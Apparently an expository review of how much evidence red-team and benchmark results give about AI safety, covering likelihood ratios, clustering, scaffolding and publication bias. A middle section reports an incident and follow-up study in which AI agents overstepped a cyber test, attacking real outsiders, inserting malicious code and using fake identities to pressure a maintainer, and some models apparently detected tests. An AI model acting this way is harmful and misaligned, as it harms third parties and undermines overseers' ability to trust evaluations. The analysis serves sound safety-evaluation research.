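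| Failure rate if unsafe | Clean record | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 times, towards acceptable | 6.8 times, towards acceptable |
| 0.5% | 3.7 times, towards acceptable | 1.8 times, towards acceptable |
| 0.1% | 1.3 times, towards acceptable | 1.5 times, towards unsafe |
| 0.01% | 1.03 times, towards acceptable | 1.9 times, towards unsafe |
| 0.001% | 1.003 times, towards acceptable | 2.0 times, towards unsafe |

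The crossing rate is the value of p at which the two results are equally strong evidence. For small p, the logarithm of Λ₀ is about −np(1 − r), and the logarithm of Λ₁ is about ln(1/r) − np(1 − r). These have the same size, with opposite signs, when

p = ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)].

For 520 trials and r = one half, the crossing rate is 0.13 percent. The clean record is stronger evidence than the single failure at rates above this, and weaker at rates below it. The crossing rate is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so with 100,000 trials it is about 0.0007 percent.

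This result is correct but narrower than it sounds. In the top two rows of the table, one failure in 520 is evidence that the system is acceptable, because an unsafe system would have failed about five times in the first row and between two and three times in the second. Kaur notes that as p rises, a single failure starts to count in the system's favor at twice the crossing rate. With 520 trials, a single failure counts against the system, but less strongly than a clean record would have counted for it, only when p is between about 0.13 and 0.27 percent. Kaur's broader point about clean records still holds where an unsafe system would fail often.

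### How many trials a clean record needs

Setting Λ₀ equal to a target, τ, and solving for n gives the number of trials that a clean record needs:

n = ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)], or approximately −ln τ / [p(1 − r)].

Kaur's figures, again with r = one half, are these:

| What a clean record would do | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the odds towards safety by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
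| Have less than a 5% chance of occurring if the system is unsafe | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Shift the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Shift the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Testing for a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. Passing all 520 of AdvBench's requests is enough to shift the odds tenfold against a failure rate of 1 percent, but a system that fails 0.1 percent of the time would still have a 59 percent chance of passing them all.

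The right row depends on the stakes. Let L be the harm from releasing an unsafe system divided by the harm from delaying a safe one, and let O be the odds, before the test, that the system is unsafe. Kaur shows that releasing the system makes sense only if the likelihood ratio is no higher than 1/(L × O). A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times worse than a needless delay should use the bottom row. One who has good reason to put the odds at one to ten needs the test to shift them only tenfold.

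These numbers also depend on r, because similar failure rates are harder to tell apart than very different ones. If the acceptable system failed a tenth as often as the unsafe one, instead of half as often, a tenfold shift at a rate of 1 percent would take 255 trials instead of 458.

It takes many more trials to compare two models' failure rates than to show, from a run with no failures, that one model's rate is low. If one model fails on 1 percent of prompts and another on 0.5 percent, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With AdvBench, the chance is about 23 percent. A benchmark may therefore be large enough to show that a model fails less than 1 percent of the time but too small to show that it is safer than its predecessor.

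Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a single result can shift the odds within a fixed budget. If the budget allows at most 100,000 independent trials, a clean record cannot even double the odds of safety for failures that occur less than about 1.4 times in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger is this rare, because the true rates are mostly unknown. But where a single failure could be catastrophic, even a rate this low may matter, and the case for safety would have to rest on something other than a clean benchmark.

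### Telling safe systems from unsafe ones

Skilled attackers can reveal more than a fixed set of prompts, in far fewer trials. To cover both methods, Kaur replaces the two failure rates with the probabilities that a procedure succeeds against an unsafe system, q₁, and against an acceptable one, q₀. If the procedure fails in all n independent campaigns, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n. The strength of this evidence depends on the gap between q₁ and q₀, which Kaur calls discrimination.

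If a red team breaks 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones, one unsuccessful campaign multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by nine, because a campaign would be unsuccessful against 90 percent of acceptable systems but only 10 percent of unsafe ones. A set of prompts that makes an unsafe system fail in 0.1 percent of trials, and an acceptable one in 0.05 percent, would need about 4,400 trials without a failure to shift the odds as much.

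Another team could truthfully advertise the same 90 percent success rate against unsafe systems, but it also breaks 85 percent of acceptable ones. One failed campaign by this team shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Five shift them by a factor of 7.6, which is still less than a single failed campaign by the other team.

The difference between the teams matters just as much when the attack works. A breach by the discriminating team multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by nine, while a breach by the other team raises them by only 6 percent. The second team's report may still help the owner fix the flaw, but the breach is very weak evidence that the system is less safe than others.

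Kaur's argument favours skilled red teaming over large fixed benchmarks, which is a convenient conclusion for a researcher at a security company, but anyone can check the algebra. The weak point is the inputs, because the values of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.1 are illustrations and a real team would have to measure its own.

### Why a clean record needs a positive control

A positive control is a test on a system known to have the flaw. Without one, nobody knows q₁, and a clean record could mean either that the system is safe or that the testers would have missed the flaw. If q₁ is no higher than q₀, even a thousand failed campaigns are no evidence of safety. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build suitable reference models, but that almost none publish how often their tests catch the flaw in them.

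Medical researchers face the same problem. When researchers report that a drug had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly they looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. For example, a trial that never measured hearing would be poor evidence that a drug does not damage hearing.

AISI's Zero Energy results show how a control can work in AI testing. GPT-5.6 Sol might have failed because the network was impossible to break into or because a fault in the test stopped every model. The two Astra models succeeded, which rules out the first explanation and makes the second unlikely. Their success does not show how often the test would detect a model that is only just capable of such an attack.

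A control is also a sample, and often a small one. Suppose a red team finds a planted flaw in 9 of 10 control campaigns. The estimate of q₁ is 90 percent, but the exact 95 percent interval runs from about 55 to nearly 100 percent. If q₀ is 10 percent, one later failed campaign shifts the odds by a factor of nine if q₁ is 90 percent, but by only about two if q₁ is 55 percent.

Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a system that the testers have good reason to believe is acceptable. When no good estimate exists, Kaur suggests using an upper limit on q₀, which would tend to understate the evidence for safety. Controls can also mislead if the target behaves differently when it detects a test. A reference model whose flaw still shows during testing would then make the procedure look more sensitive than it is.

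### Concluding that a capability is absent

Developers sometimes use failed attempts to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability, such as the ability to carry out a cyberattack. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, sets out a formal test for this. The tester chooses a threshold success rate, p₀, runs n independent trials and counts the successes. The tester starts by assuming that the model's true success rate is at least p₀, and rejects that assumption only if a count as low as the one observed would be improbable at p₀.

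Passing the test shows that the model's success rate is below the threshold, not that it is zero. With a 5 percent error limit and no successes, an exact test of this kind needs 29 trials for a threshold of 10 percent, 59 for 5 percent and 299 for 1 percent. If the model succeeds once, the 1 percent threshold requires 473 trials. Ten runs, a typical number in AISI's network tests, are too few for any threshold below 26 percent, even if the model fails them all.

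The minimum number of trials may still be too few in practice. Suppose the threshold is 1 percent and a model's true rate is 0.2 percent. That model has only a 55 percent chance of producing no successes in 299 trials, so nearly half the time the tester would fail to show that a sufficiently safe model was below the threshold. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones had too little statistical power for the thresholds their policy claims implied.

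They also propose a sequential test, which lets the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. After each trial, the tester updates the likelihood ratio between an unsafe rate and a safe one, and stops once the ratio crosses a limit set in advance. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40 percent fewer trials on average than a fixed-size test.

The savings depend on which safe rate the tester chooses. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on automated driving, criticises one way of setting this rate as arbitrary and notes that it strongly affects how much testing is needed. Suppose the unsafe rate is 1 percent and the tester accepts a 5 percent chance of error in either direction. If no failures occur, the tester can stop after 326 trials with a safe rate of 0.1 percent, but needs 585 with a safe rate of 0.5 percent.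 A tester who sets the rate after seeing the results could choose whichever one gives the preferred answer.

Testing for many capabilities at once increases the chance of wrongly clearing at least one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections. The simpler one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of error by the number of capabilities. For ten capabilities, each test may have only a 0.5 percent chance of error, which raises the number of clean trials needed for a 1 percent threshold from 299 to 528 per capability.

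All these guarantees assume independent trials, and they cover only the rate at which the model succeeds under the tester's procedure.

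## Why results from a few sites do not carry over to others

Attempts at the same site tend to have similar results because the model, settings and safeguards are the same. A tester who attacks one company's assistant a thousand times will learn its failure rate very precisely but will learn little about another company's assistant.

### Two layers of chance

When a tester makes several attempts at each of a few sites, chance affects the result in two ways. The chosen sites may be easier or harder to breach than most, and the attempts at each site may succeed more or less often than its true breach rate. Making more attempts at each site averages out the luck of individual attempts, but not the luck of which sites the tester picked.

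How much this matters depends on the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, a number from 0 to 1 for how alike results from the same site are. At 0, attempts at one site are no more alike than attempts at different sites. At 1, every attempt at a given site has the same result. If p is the average breach rate across all sites, the variance of the tester's estimate is

variance = [p(1 − p) / k] × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / m].

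As m grows, the term (1 − ρ)/m shrinks towards zero, but ρ stays where it is. Only a larger k reduces its effect.

If all the attempts were independent, the variance would be p(1 − p)/(km). The first variance divided by the second is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of independent attempts that would give the same information as the actual attempts. It equals the number of actual attempts divided by the design effect. With 4 sites, 25 attempts at each and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 8.2, so the effective sample size is about 12 rather than 100.

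| Sites | Attempts per site | Total attempts | Effective sample size (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 12.2 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 13.3 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 45.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

With four sites, the effective sample size cannot exceed k/ρ, or about 13. Going from 25 attempts per site to 1,000 adds roughly one effective trial, while spreading the original 100 attempts over 20 sites nearly quadruples the effective sample size.

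The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. If ρ were 0.05, the 100 attempts at four sites would provide about as much information as 45 independent attempts. Testers seldom know ρ in advance, and they can't estimate it from a single site because they have no other site to compare it with. The same arithmetic applies to prompts, since 50 rewordings of one request form a cluster much as 50 attempts at one site do.

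### The average site and the next site

Suppose a tester makes 20 attempts at each of four companies and succeeds 2, 4, 8 and 14 times. The breach rates are 10, 20, 40 and 70 percent, and their average is 35 percent. Treating the 80 attempts as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 25 to 46 percent, which is far too narrow because attempts at the same company tend to have similar results. The results imply a correlation (ρ) of about 0.25 between attempts at the same company, so the 80 attempts give about as much information about the average rate as 14 independent ones.

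A better method treats the four rates as four observations. Their standard deviation, s, is 26.5 percentage points. The usual interval for the average of a small sample is the t-interval,

average ± t × s / √k,

where t is 3.18 for four observations. It runs from −7 to 77 percent.

That interval is for the average of all the sites the four might represent. The owner of a fifth company has a different question, which is what breach rate the tester would find there. Answering it requires a prediction interval, which allows for the error in the average and also for how far a single site may lie from it:

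average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k).

For the fifth company, this interval runs from −59 to 129 percent.

The formulas produce impossible breach rates, below zero or above 100 percent, because they assume a symmetrical, bell-shaped spread with no limits. One remedy is to convert each rate to its logit, ln[p / (1 − p)], which can take any value, calculate the interval from the logits, and convert it back to percentages.

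| Method | 95% confidence interval for the average site | 95% prediction interval for the next site |
|---|---|---|
| t-interval on the percentages | −7% to 77% | −59% to 129% |
| t-interval on the logits | 5% to 79% | 0.4% to 98% |

The second row contains only possible rates, but its centre of 31 percent describes a typical site rather than the arithmetic average. The four sites' results differ so much that the owner of a fifth can infer almost nothing from them about what to expect.

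Testing more companies would narrow the confidence interval much more than the prediction interval. With 40 companies that had the same average and spread on the logit scale, the confidence interval would be 23 to 41 percent, but the prediction interval would still be 3 to 87 percent, because the differences between companies would remain.

Converting the observed rates to logits fails for a site with no breaches, where the logit is undefined, and it gives 2 breaches in 20 attempts the same weight as 200 in 2,000. A beta-binomial model avoids both problems. It draws each site's true rate from a beta distribution and treats the breaches at that site as a count out of a known number of attempts. A logit model that works from the counts and gives each site its own level also avoids both problems.

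A beta distribution with an average of 35 percent and a ρ of 0.25 puts 95 percent of sites between about 2 and 85 percent. This range is too narrow because it is calculated as if the average and ρ were known, and four companies are enough only for rough estimates of them.

### How a change of software moves a safety score

Sites can also be different configurations of the same model. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether safety scores hold when a developer puts a model inside a scaffold, software that organises the model's work into steps. In the preregistered main study, Gringras gave the same 2,617 test items to six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2.

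The items came from four benchmarks. They covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's opinion to please them) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Each model answered in four configurations:

- Direct: the model received the item and answered it.
- ReAct: the model could reason in steps and use simple tools, such as a calculator.
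- Multi-agent: a second copy of the model criticised the answer, and the first copy could then revise it once.
- Map-reduce: the model split the item into parts, answered each part separately and combined the answers.

The study produced 62,808 responses, and Gringras analysed the 60,112 that remained after exclusions. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more bad answer for every 14 items. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered it by 0.8 points. Gringras had decided in advance to treat any change within two points either way as practically equivalent to none. Both results fell within that margin, so they are evidence that the average effect is small, not just a failure to detect one.

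Map-reduce probably did worse because it changed the questions. Most items were multiple-choice, and splitting them up usually removed the answer options, so the model answered open-ended questions, which the evaluator had not intended. In a further experiment with five models, open-ended versions of the same items scored 4.8 points higher on bias and 19.6 points higher on sycophancy, but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Gringras scored the two formats by different methods, so these gaps do not show that the models became safer or less safe.

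In the same experiment, a scaffold that passed the whole question to three workers and combined their answers made almost no difference. On open-ended questions, 837 of 1,100 answers were safe or correct with the scaffold and 843 without it. On multiple-choice questions, the count was 772 either way.

The averages hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy items, map-reduce raised Llama 4's score by 18.8 points, making it less sycophantic, but lowered Opus 4.6's by 16.8. Results from either model alone would have been misleading about the other. The type of scaffold explained just 0.5 percent of the variation in outcomes, against 15.1 percent for the choice of benchmark, but opposite effects like these can cancel out in the scaffold figure.

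Gringras also estimated how reliable a single combined safety score would be, and got 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. The estimate was very uncertain despite tens of thousands of responses, probably because they came from only six models and four benchmarks.

Each item could contribute up to 24 responses, one for each model in each configuration. Gringras allowed for this by resampling whole items when calculating the main intervals, so those intervals reflect variation between items but not between models in general, because the six models were chosen for variety rather than at random. The scaffolds were also simple versions built for the study. Most items were ordinary questions rather than attacks, and attack success rates may be more or less sensitive to scaffolding than these scores.

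### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. It gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models went beyond the test in 10 of the runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused.

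Ten of the 122 runs were affected, or 8 percent, but no model in the test is known to have had a rate near that. AISI gives the number of runs for two of the models, which leaves 44 runs for the other five. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the affected runs were by Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
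|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The pooled rate depends on how often AISI ran each model. It would have been 3.4 percent if AISI had run all seven models equally often and each model's rate had stayed the same, and 21 percent if AISI had run only Mythos 5.

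The clean record of the other five models is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the 44 runs were divided about evenly among them, each model had around nine. A model as prone to unsanctioned actions as Mythos 5 would have about a 12 percent chance of taking none in nine independent runs.

For Mythos 5, the exact 95% interval would be 10 to 36 percent if its 43 runs were independent, but they were not. AISI writes that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. An agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public, so the one affected run outside Mythos 5 was also partly a result of an earlier run.

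In a number of the runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the permitted scope. This does not fully explain the behaviour, because AISI also saw it in runs with the correct instructions. But because of shared causes like this, the ten affected runs count as fewer than ten independent observations, and the 19 actions as far fewer than 19.

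There were also only two networks. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.3 between runs on the same network, even an unlimited number of runs would tell us no more about what would happen on a third network than roughly seven independent trials. AISI acknowledges that the incident cannot show how common this behaviour is elsewhere.

### From one incident to 100 scenarios

AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then tested the behaviour at many more sites. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, with two to five repetitions of each. They gave the model a cybersecurity challenge in each scenario and measured whether it would attack an outsider unconnected to the challenge. If the correlation between runs at the same site (ρ) is 0.3, 500 runs spread over 100 scenarios are equivalent to about 227 independent trials, while 500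 runs on two networks are equivalent to fewer than seven.

| Model | Runs | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Mythos 5 was again far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to attack outsiders in the simulated runs, but the rates differed from those in the incident. Mythos 5 took some unsanctioned action in 21 percent of its runs in July, but went as far as trying to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of the simulated ones. One possible reason is that every simulated run began with a summary of failed attempts at the challenge, which may have pushed the models towards other routes.

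Clustering also makes a count of zero weaker evidence of a low rate. If Opus 5.5's 300 runs were independent, its count of zero would put the 95% upper bound on its rate at 1 percent. If the three repetitions of each scenario always had the same result, the runs would amount to only 100 independent trials, and the bound would be 3 percent.

A hundred scenarios are much better than one incident, but they are not a random sample of the situations in which people use these models. An automated process wrote them all, and Opus 5 simulated the surrounding world in every run. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might behave differently on the real internet. The newer Anthropic models suspected a test of their alignment much more often than Mythos 5 did, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether those models' low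 rates reflect better behaviour or better detection of tests.

### What would justify a wider claim

According to Kaur, any inference from a test to deployment requires enough trials, test inputs that represent those the system will receive in use, and robustness that extends beyond the particular items tested. More attempts at the same sites help only with the number of trials.

Choosing sites at random from a list of the whole population is the simplest way to make them representative. It removes the bias that arises when, for example, only worried companies volunteer. It also makes the spread among the chosen sites a fair guide to the spread among the rest. But estimates from a small random sample are still imprecise. Even if the four companies were a random sample, the prediction interval would still run from 0.4 to 98 percent.

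Stratification can make better use of a limited number of sites. The tester divides the population into groups that are likely to differ, samples each group, and weights each group's results by its share of the population. Suppose testers can breach 30 percent of assistants that can send email and 5 percent of those that can't. If one assistant in five can send email, the overall rate is 10 percent. A tester who visited equal numbers of both and took a simple average would report 17.5 percent. Stratification helps most when sites within a group are similar, and the tester has to know which differences matter.

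A causal explanation can support a wider claim with fewer sites. One way to find one is to change a single feature of a site and see whether the result changes. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the July attack in a simulation, from an edited summary of what Mythos 5 had done so far. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every one of 25 runs. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. This suggests that Mythos 5 would not reliably stop elsewhere when given evidence that a target is real, but that an explicit prohibition would usually help. However, all 50 runs started from the same incident, so they are a detailed study of one site.

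Whether a clean result holds at other sites also depends on why the model did not attack. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 tried to deliver malicious code in the 100 scenarios. In their written reasoning, GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly said that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's record is therefore less likely to hold at a site where attacking is easier. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model's written reasoning may not reveal what drives its behaviour.

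Knowing the cause does not always let an engineer predict the effect. An engineer can check whether another scaffold removes the answer options from a multiple-choice question, as map-reduce did in Gringras's study. But scores for Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 moved in opposite directions on the sycophancy items, so the engineer would still have to test a new model to learn whether its score would rise or fall.

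The case for generalising from a single site is strongest when the flaw is in a component that many sites share. Suppose a security firm used one flaw to break into six clients that all use the same supplier's assistant. Those breaches are weak evidence of how many companies are vulnerable, because they are so highly correlated that six show little more than one would. But each is a serious warning to the supplier's other customers, whose assistant may have the same flaw.

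If the testers trace a breach to the assistant itself, a breach at one site can be reason enough to warn everyone who uses that version. The testers still have to check whether other sites expose the faulty part in the same way and whether some have a safeguard that blocks the attack. A result with no breaches is harder to extend to other customers, because an assistant that resisted every attack at a company where it could only read public documents might still fail at one where it can read private email and send replies.

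## How choosing targets and results distorts the picture

Red-team results come from a nonrandom sample of companies, and only a nonrandom sample of the testers' findings becomes public. Selection affects which systems a red team attacks, which attacks it tries, and which results outsiders see. Each of these choices can distort the apparent failure rate, even if every published result is accurate.

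| Filter | Developer that wants a clean result | Vendor that wants an alarming one |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Tests the newest version with all safeguards on | Picks easy targets, or relies on clients who already suspect a problem |
| Attacks | Tries attacks that it has trained the model to resist | Reuses attacks that worked on earlier clients |
| Publication | Leaves out breaches | Leaves out engagements without a breach |

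In the table, the developer's choices all lower the apparent failure rate and the vendor's all raise it, but these biases can be reversed. A vendor's clients may be careful companies that are harder to breach than average, and the vendor benefits from a clean result if the client was using its product. Before a release, a developer has good reason to use the strongest attacks it can find, so that it can fix flaws before criminals exploit them. Its private tests may therefore be much tougher than the ones it publishes.

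Evaluators can also choose which versions of a model to report on. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed template for reporting AI evaluations, includes a question about whether evaluators tested earlier versions without reporting the results. The selection of attacks also depends on when testers stop, since a tester who quits after the first breach will report different results from one who continues.

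Developers may be reluctant to reveal stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges the same problem in model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its tests. Both papers base their argument on developers' incentives and do not count withheld results.

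### How much the publication filter can distort a rate

The size of the distortion is easiest to calculate with odds. The odds of a breach are the number of engagements with a breach divided by the number without one, so a breach rate of 20 percent means odds of 0.25. If a firm publishes some share of its breaches and a different share of its clean engagements, then on average

observed odds = true odds × (probability of publishing a breach / probability of publishing a clean result).

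Suppose a vendor runs 1,000 engagements and breaches the target in 200. It publishes 90 percent of the breaches and 10 percent of the other results. Readers see 180 breaches and 80 clean results, an apparent breach rate of 69 percent. The usual 95% interval around that figure would run from about 63 to 75 percent, far above the true rate of 20 percent. More engagements at the same publication rates would narrow the interval but leave it centered near 69 percent.

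A developer with the opposite preference would report 2.7 percent for systems with the same true rate. Averaging the two reports would not help, because the midpoint is 36 percent.

| True breach rate | No preference | Breaches 3 times as likely to appear | 9 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 32% | 61% |
| 20% | 20% | 43% | 69% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 97% |

The formula is a simple case of one in *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017). The general formula weights each possible result by its chance of being published. Only the ratio of these chances affects the distortion, so a vendor that publishes 9 percent of its breaches and 1 percent of its clean results distorts the breach rate exactly as much as one that publishes 90 percent and 10 percent.

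Andrews and Kasy estimated the ratio in several fields. In experimental economics and psychology, statistically significant results were over 30 times more likely to be published than insignificant ones. In research on minimum wages, studies that found a significant loss of jobs were about three times more likely to be published than studies that found no significant effect. For trials of mass deworming, insignificant results seemed more likely to be published, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no preference. A ninefold preference is therefore plausible for this kind of bias, though it was not measured in red-team reports.

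The target filter follows the same arithmetic. If companies that a red team could breach are twice as likely to hire one, the odds of a breach among tested companies are double the true odds, even before publication. If breaches are also nine times as likely to be published, a true rate of 20 percent would look like 82 percent. The attack filter does not fit the formula, because changing the attacks changes whether a given system counts as breached.

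A reader who knew the ratio could divide by it to recover the true odds. Andrews and Kasy show how to estimate it by repeating the published studies, without seeing any unpublished results. Suppose independent testers repeat every engagement a vendor has published. In 36 cases the vendor reported a breach and the retest finds none, and in 4 cases the reverse happens. Without selective publication, the two kinds of disagreement should be about equally common, so these counts suggest that the vendor is nine times as likely to publish a result when it finds a breach as when it doesn't.

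The method would be hard to use on real red-team reports. Clients usually want to fix known flaws, and retesting a repaired system would make the vendor look more selective than it was. The method also requires some published clean results. The hypothetical security firm from earlier, which ran 12 engagements and published three breaches, has published no clean results, so its observed odds are infinite and remain infinite when divided by any ratio.

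### What three breaches mean without a denominator

Suppose the true breach rate is 10 percent. If a firm ran only three engagements, the probability that all three ended in breaches would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. Three published breaches would then be strong evidence that the rate is higher than 10 percent. But if the firm ran 20 engagements, it had a 32 percent chance of getting at least three breaches. It could then publish three breaches and leave out the other results.

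The table compares a breach rate of 10 percent with one of 50 percent, assuming that the engagements are independent and that the firm publishes exactly three breaches whenever it has at least three. The last column gives the likelihood ratio in favour of the higher rate.

| Engagements run | Chance of three or more breaches at a 10% rate | At a 50% rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 12.5% | 125 |
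| 12 | 11% | 98% | 8.8 |
| 20 | 32% | 99.98% | 3.1 |
| 50 | 89% | over 99.99% | 1.1 |

The three reports are identical in every row. If the firm ran only three engagements, the reports are very strong evidence that breaches are common. If it ran 50, they are almost no evidence, because a firm with that many clients would probably have three breaches to publish at either breach rate. Someone who doesn't know how many engagements the firm ran can't tell which row applies.

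### Bounds that assume nothing about the missing results

Readers who know the denominator still don't know the unpublished results. The economist Charles Manski developed a method for handling missing data that starts by assuming nothing about the missing values. It involves calculating the rate twice, once with every missing result set to its lowest possible value and once with each set to its highest.

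The invented firm's breach rate would be 3 out of 12, or 25 percent, if all nine unpublished engagements were clean, and 12 out of 12, or 100 percent, if all nine found a breach. The true rate among the 12 clients lies between these bounds. The gap between them, 75 percentage points, equals the share of engagements that the firm did not publish. The bounds account for missing results but not for chance, so they aren't a confidence interval, and they apply only to the firm's own clients.

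If readers don't know that the firm ran 12 engagements, they can't calculate the lower bound either. Three breaches could mean a rate of 100 percent in three engagements or 1 percent in 300, so readers know only that the rate was above zero.

Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, applied this method early in the pandemic, when health authorities mostly tested people who had symptoms or had been near an infected person. By April 6, 2020, fewer than 2 percent of people in Illinois, New York and Italy had taken a test. With no assumptions about untested people, the bounds on the share of people infected were more than 98 percentage points wide in all three places.

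Manski and Molinari then assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested ones, which was credible given who was getting tests. This assumption narrowed the range for Illinois to between 0.1 and 51.7 percent. The upper limit stayed high partly because they allowed for up to 40 percent of negative tests being wrong.

A similar assumption for a security vendor would be that its unpublished engagements had a breach rate no higher than its published ones. All three of the invented firm's published engagements were breaches, so the assumption only limits the breach rate in the other nine to at most 100 percent, which rules nothing out.

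The assumption becomes useful once the firm publishes some reports without breaches. Suppose it had released five reports, three with breaches and two without. With no assumptions, the breach rate among the 12 clients would lie between 25 and 83 percent. If the breach rate in the seven unpublished engagements was no higher than the 60 percent in the published ones, at most four of the seven had breaches, and the upper bound falls to 58 percent.

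Readers can also assume a limit on how selective the firm was. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) does this for COVID-19 and shows how the upper bounds change as the limit on selectivity gets stricter. If the invented firm was at most three times as likely to publish a breach as a clean result, at least four of its 12 engagements ended in a breach, and the range narrows to between 33 and 58 percent. This narrower range is much more useful, but someone has to justify the limit of three.

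### Why sceptical readers should force full disclosure

Two papers from 1981 argue that a company should not be able to benefit from hiding bad results. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may stay silent but cannot lie. If the seller labels the box "at least six apples", a buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume that the box is empty. Any seller with at least one apple therefore does better by revealing the number. Economists call this unravelling.

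*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. In equilibrium, buyers assume that whatever he withholds is unfavourable, so his best response is to disclose everything.

A vendor that sells protection benefits from publishing breaches. If readers know that the invented firm ran 12 engagements and published three breaches, they should assume that it would have published a fourth if it had found one. They should conclude that exactly three clients were breached, a rate of 25 percent. A developer benefits from publishing clean results, so if it ran 12 tests and published three clean ones, readers should assume that the other nine found breaches. In both cases, the sceptical reader picks the end of Manski's range that is least favourable to the publisher.

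This conclusion is much more precise than the bounds, but it depends on the publisher's motives. If the firm left out six further breaches because those clients refused permission, the true rate would be 75 percent and the sceptical reader would be badly wrong.

### Why the argument fails when nobody knows what the seller holds

Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers nevertheless withhold information that would affect the share price but not future earnings. One of Dye's explanations is that investors don't know whether a manager has any information. A manager with bad news can then keep quiet and be mistaken for one with no news.

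Suppose that 60 of 100 developers have commissioned a red team, and that half of all their systems can be broken. The 30 developers with clean results publish them. The other 70 publish nothing, 30 because they found a breach and 40 because they never tested. Half of the untested systems can also be broken, so 50 of the 70 silent developers, or 71 percent, have a breakable system. A developer that has found a breach stays silent because readers will then see a 71 percent chance that its system is vulnerable, whereas publishing would make them certain.

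If 96 of the 100 developers had tested, 48 would publish clean results. Of the 52 silent ones, 50 (96 percent) would have a breakable system. Staying silent would still be slightly better than admitting a breach. That advantage disappears only when readers are sure that every developer has a result.

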